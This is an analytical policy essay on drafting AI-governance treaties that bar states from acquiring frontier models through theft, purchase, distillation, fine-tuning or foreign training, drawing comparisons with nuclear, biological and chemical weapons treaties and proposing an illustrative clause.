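Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty in which each state would prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of AI models above 10^24 FLOP. (*How to Catch a GPU* gives Miotti's ceiling as 10^27, presumably from another proposal.) Because the draft bans possession, a state that had such a model would be in breach however it got it, including by theft or purchase. But DeepSeek-V3 is above the limit, so everyone who has downloaded it would have a prohibited model. A student model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would escape the ban unless it counted as human-level or "highly dangerous"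 AI, which the draft bans at any size. Miotti would also have states regulate models above 10^21 FLOP and prepare to withdraw network access to a dangerous model in an emergency.

The MIRI draft sounds the broadest because each party promises not to develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means", though that phrase doesn't clearly cover copying a finished model. An earlier public version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same phrase. The MIRI draft also forbids activities that "materially advance toward ASI", but only "as described in this Agreement", and the activities described are chiefly training, research, and making and using chips. The MIRI draft doesn't ban possessing or receiving a model, stealing weights, or training on another model's outputs.

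A few provisions come close:

- Training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques, and the draft counts "data generation" among the methods of making frontier models. The treaty body could presumably refuse to approve distillation. It could also look for a teacher's answers in the training data, which developers must report. Smaller runs escape both checks.
- Nobody may sell or transfer AI chips without the treaty body's authorisation, but there is no matching rule for weights.
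- When the treaty body tests a model, other parties get no access to it unless its owner agrees. The draft therefore seems to assume that owners may share their models.
- In a separate list of things governments could do today, Scher and colleagues recommend better security against proliferation to terrorists and rogue states. The treaty text doesn't require it.

These gaps make sense given the draft's purpose. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models weren't obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so it mattered less who had a copy. Negotiators can't assume this if models are more capable when they start.

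| Text | What a state may not do | Covers keeping? | Covers private firms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | Receive, manufacture, otherwise acquire, seek or receive help with manufacture | Not expressly | Not expressly |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Develop, produce, stockpile, otherwise acquire, retain, transfer | Yes | Yes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile, retain, transfer, use | Yes | Yes |
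| Miotti's draft, 2023 | Allow development, deployment, transfer, possession or use | Yes | Yes |
| MIRI draft, 2025 | Develop or deploy superintelligence "by any means"; train above the limits | No | Yes, for training |

### Things of the same kind

Courts in English-speaking countries often read general words at the end of a list as covering only things of the same kind as the listed items, a rule lawyers call *ejusdem generis*. In 1931 the US Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for moving a stolen aeroplane across state lines. The law listed cars, trucks and motorcycles, followed by "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails", which the court read as meaning vehicles that run on land. Congress added aircraft to the law in 1945.

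The *ejusdem generis* rule is weaker between states. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpretation starts from a treaty's ordinary meaning, context and purpose, and the convention doesn't mention the rule. But neighbouring words are part of the context, so an accused government could still argue that they limit what "otherwise acquiring" covers.

Whether the rule would exclude distillation depends on the words listed before "otherwise acquire". If a treaty said "steal, buy, lease or otherwise acquire", every listed item would be a way of getting an existing copy from somebody. Distillation produces a new model, so it would probably fall outside the ban. If the treaty said "train, fine-tune or otherwise acquire", someone who stole a model could argue that the clause covers only ways of making one, even though that result would be absurd.

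The reading rule does not exclude distillation under the NPT's wording, "manufacture or otherwise acquire". The phrase has only one specific word, "manufacture", which is too little to establish a kind, and "otherwise" suggests methods unlike manufacture. Broader verbs still wouldn't cover a student model below the treaty's limit, because the definition of a prohibited model leaves it out.

Drafters can avoid most of this trouble by putting the general words first and introducing the list with "including". The MIRI draft does this in its rule on research, which forbids parties to assist banned work, "including by funding, procuring, hosting, supervising, teaching, publishing". Scher and colleagues chose the long list so that every state involved would be responsible when a company in one country hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. The Argentine company with chips in Norway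 and engineers in Portugal is almost exactly such a case. But the list covers banned research, and a training run that uses well-known methods may not be research.

### General words, a list, or duties on holders

The argument for relying on general words goes roughly like this:

1. A treaty should care whether a state ends up with a prohibited model, not how it got it.
2. Nobody can foresee every route, and general words cover new ones.
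3. A list encourages people to argue that whatever it leaves out is allowed.

The Biological Weapons Convention is good evidence for the claim about new routes. It covers toxins and other biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", so it applied to genetically engineered germs without amendment, though genetic engineering had barely begun in 1972. Its members also extended it to cover use, which shows that parties can broaden a treaty by agreeing on what it means. But they may fail to agree, as the NPT's members did over a declaration in 2026. The first premise is weaker than it looks, because with distillation and fine-tuning the parties would be arguing about whether the state has a prohibited model at all. Stating that the list is not exhaustive would mostly remove the danger of having one.

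One argument for listing specific routes is that companies routinely license models, rent chips abroad and train on other models' outputs, and few of them think of this as acquiring anything dangerous. A government accused of breaking a generally worded ban will say that its companies were doing what everyone does, as Chinese officials did when they defended distillation as a standard technique. Other governments may well accept this, partly because their own companies do the same. If the treaty names the practice and sets a limit on it, the accused government can no longer use that defence.

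The peace organisation PAX made a similar case in *Getting nuclear weapons*, before the negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. PAX argued for prohibiting "any plausible pathway" to the bomb and for naming financing expressly, even though it saw a growing understanding that "assistance" already included financing. It pointed to at least ten national laws against investing in the production of cluster munitions.

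The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states adopted in July 2017, doesn't mention financing. Supporters say the ban on assistance covers it, but opponents can reply that negotiators had the chance to name it and didn't. Probably the best objection to listing routes is that if someone proposes one and the others reject it, the ban's general wording may end up weaker than if nobody had raised the subject.

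Lists also go out of date, although the MIRI draft contains a possible remedy. In an emergency, the head of its treaty body could immediately change thresholds and the boundaries of restricted research, but the change would need the council's approval to last more than 30 days. Drafters could put the list of routes in an annex that could be updated in the same way. Smaller states might be reluctant to accept this, because it would let the United States and China rewrite a promise those states had already made.

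The third approach puts the main duty on holders, requiring them to secure their weights, check their customers and control releases. Holders are few and are best placed to notice a file leaving their systems or a suspicious account. Prevention also matters more than punishment, since nobody can recall a copy once it is out.

I wouldn't be enough on its own, however.

If the only duty were on holders to protect their models, a forgoing state that stole a model from a careful company would have broken no rule. A data centre that rents out chips may not count as a holder, and a holder's government may want an ally to have the model. It is also hard to decide how much protection to require. If holders had to stop every theft, they would all be in breach as soon as a capable intelligence service got in. If they only had to make reasonable efforts, they could claim that almost anything was reasonable.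 One option is to require a named security level by a fixed date, such as SL3 immediately and SL5 when the equipment exists.

A treaty can combine all of these. General wording is enough to cover a stolen or donated copy, but distillation and fine-tuning need definitions. Only a model's holders can control its security and release.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below is this reference's own illustration. It comes from no treaty or published proposal, and its numbers are placeholders.

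> 1. A prohibited model is any model
>    (a) trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, unless its developer published the weights before this agreement took effect;
>    (b) made by giving a published model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training in total after that date; or
>    (c) trained on more than 200 million tokens of output from a model under (a) or (b), in order to reproduce its general abilities.
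> 2. No forgoing state shall make, receive or otherwise acquire a prohibited model, or keep or control one, anywhere or by any means. This includes theft, purchase, licence, takeover, training on computers abroad, training on another model's outputs, and further training of a published model. These examples do not limit the general words.
> 3. Each forgoing state shall prevent anyone on its territory, and its nationals and companies anywhere, from doing what paragraph 2 forbids. Every party shall prevent those under its jurisdiction from knowingly or negligently helping them.
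> 4. Every party shall ensure that holders under its jurisdiction secure the weights of prohibited models, check who their customers are, and publish no such weights.
> 5. Using a model over a network is not in itself acquiring or controlling it.

The two compute limits come from the MIRI draft. At 2,000 tokens per answer, 200 million tokens is 100,000 answers. The three campaigns alleged by Anthropic would all exceed that number, while the roughly 5,000 answers in the Shanghai study would fall far below it.

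| Route | Do general words reach it? | What naming it adds | Threshold or purpose test | Who answers for a private firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | Yes | Little | None, since one copy is enough | The thief's state; the holder's state if security was poor |
| Purchase | Yes, for a copy | Covers takeovers in which no file moves | Whether the buyer could order a copy | The buyer's and seller's states |
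| Foreign-hosted training | Probably | Stops the host from calling it an ordinary service | 10^24 FLOP, added up across sites | The customer's state; the host if it failed to check |
| Distillation | Mostly not | Nearly all the coverage | 200 million tokens, and a general purpose | The student's maker's state; the supplier's if it failed to check |
| Fine-tuning | Only if the result is a new model | Says when it becomes one | 10^23 FLOP in total | The state of whoever trains it past the limit |

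The ban on theft can apply whatever the state's purpose, because a state can hardly have an innocent reason for stealing a frontier model. The word "keep" also covers a copy that a state finds and doesn't give up, though a state acting in good faith would need a few days to report and delete it. The clause doesn't cover stolen training methods. Drafters could add them, but they would have to specify which methods count, and the methods change every few months.

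For takeovers, the test is whether the buyer could order the company to copy the model, so the ban would not cover a small investor with no say in management.

The distillation rule in paragraph 1(c) would have the awkward side effect of prohibiting the small, cheap models that many developers distil from their own large ones. A hospital in a forgoing state could use one over a network but not install it. The treaty body could approve particular small models after testing them, which would be slow but better than dropping the rule. The clause still allows training on answers from models published before the agreement, since everyone can use those models anyway.

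### A university and a chatbot

Suppose a university in a forgoing state pays for a foreign chatbot that runs on a prohibited model. Its linguists collect 20,000 answers of about 500 tokens each and use them to train a billion-weight model to explain grammar in a local language. The answers total about 10 million tokens, a twentieth of the limit. One pass through them takes about 6 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 6 × 10^16 FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of the amount that the MIRI draft would require a state to report.

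The university is under the limit, so the ban wouldn't cover it whatever its purpose. The purpose test matters for larger projects, such as a national translation service that trains on 500 million tokens of translated text. The service exceeds the limit but isn't meant to reproduce the teacher's general abilities.

The Chemical Weapons Convention combines quantity and purpose in much the same way. Its members keep the right to "otherwise acquire" toxic chemicals for industry, farming, research and medicine, according to a summary on the legal site Indian Kanoon, but the types and amounts must fit the purpose. A waterworks may hold tonnes of chlorine, but a ministry may not hold the same amount in artillery shells.

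Purpose is still hard to prove, as it was under William Foster's test for nuclear manufacture. The MIRI draft avoids the need for proof by stating that unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An AI agreement could similarly presume that any model trained on more than 200 million tokens has a general purpose, and let the developer rebut this by showing its training data. This would not be a heavy burden for a translation service that had kept its records.

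A clause that requires both tests to be met would not cover a laboratory that chose 5,000 excellent coding answers to improve its own strong model. The laboratory would have the forbidden purpose but stay far below the limit. A limit low enough to cover it would also cover the linguists, whose department would then need legal advice to train a grammar tutor.

### Which state answers for a company

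The NPT has no express rule on private companies because the superpowers rejected Egypt's 1967 amendment to add one. Later treaties included such a rule. Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention requires members to take any national measures necessary to prohibit and prevent what the treaty bans, according to UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires members to apply their criminal law to their own nationals abroad.

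Pakistan's law on chemical weapons, reproduced on the website Derechos, applies the treaty's prohibitions to individuals by stating that "No person shall" develop, produce or otherwise acquire such a weapon. The treaty required Pakistan to control private dealers in chemical weapons, but Pakistan had no similar duty under the NPT to control A. Q. Khan. In April 2004, a few months after Libya gave up its programme, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 closed much of that gap by requiring every state to prohibit non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

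Both AI drafts cover companies, at least for training. A party to the MIRI draft may not "permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed the limits, and Miotti would make each state responsible for regulating developers under its jurisdiction. That leaves some doubt about whether Argentina must stop the Argentine company that trains in Norway. Norway clearly has jurisdiction over the data centre. Argentina can regulate its companies abroad, but it could argue that the run took place in Norway's jurisdiction. Paragraph 3 of the illustrative clause rules out that argument by covering nationals and companies "anywhere".

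In 2007 the International Court of Justice held that states must use all means reasonably available to them to prevent genocide, but do not breach that duty merely because genocide occurs. By the same standard, Argentina would breach a duty to prevent banned training runs if it had no law against them or ignored a report of one, and Norway would if it never required its data centres to ask who their customers were. A state whose police investigated promptly and found nothing would not be in breach.

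### Naming a route that nobody can detect

Some breaches would leave little evidence. A stolen or purchased model doesn't appear in the state's training records, and none of the distillation studies tested a student model whose teacher only graded its outputs. Drafters might reasonably ask why they should forbid something they can't detect.

The Biological Weapons Convention suggests that a ban can be useful even without inspectors. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain. The British and American governments could then accuse Moscow of breaking a treaty it had signed, rather than just complain about a policy they disliked, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Evidence about an AI model could also turn up years later, through a defector or an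 intercepted message. Meanwhile, many companies would obey the rule from the start because their lawyers would tell them to.

The same history can support the opposite view. The convention failed to stop the Soviet programme for well over a decade, while the United States had given up its own. States that comply may conclude that they were foolish to do so and start to doubt the treaty's other rules. Scher and colleagues note that the 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect.

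Weak detection can also produce false accusations. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government said the Soviet Union had probably exceeded the limit, but many seismologists thought the government had overestimated the size of the explosions, because the rock at the Soviet site carried shock waves unusually well. The treaty took effect only in 1990, after the two sides agreed on better ways to measure the explosions. Tests for distillation could cause similar disputes, given how often some of them identified the wrong teacher model.

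It seems right for a ban to name theft and secret transfers, even though inspectors would miss many of them. An unenforced rule probably does the most damage when large numbers of people break it openly, as they would if a ban covered keeping published models or removing those models' refusals. Few governments will steal a frontier model, and one that is caught can't excuse the theft as common practice.

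Distillation is harder, because many companies practise it. A limit helps only if someone might notice when a customer exceeds it. The smallest campaign that Anthropic says it caught had 150,000 exchanges, or about 300 million tokens at 2,000 per exchange. A limit of 200 million tokens is therefore close to the smallest volume a supplier has claimed to detect. At $15 per million tokens, reaching that limit would cost only $3,000. A careful distiller could probably spend that much unnoticed, but a company that built its whole training programme on a rival's answers would have to exceed the limit many times.
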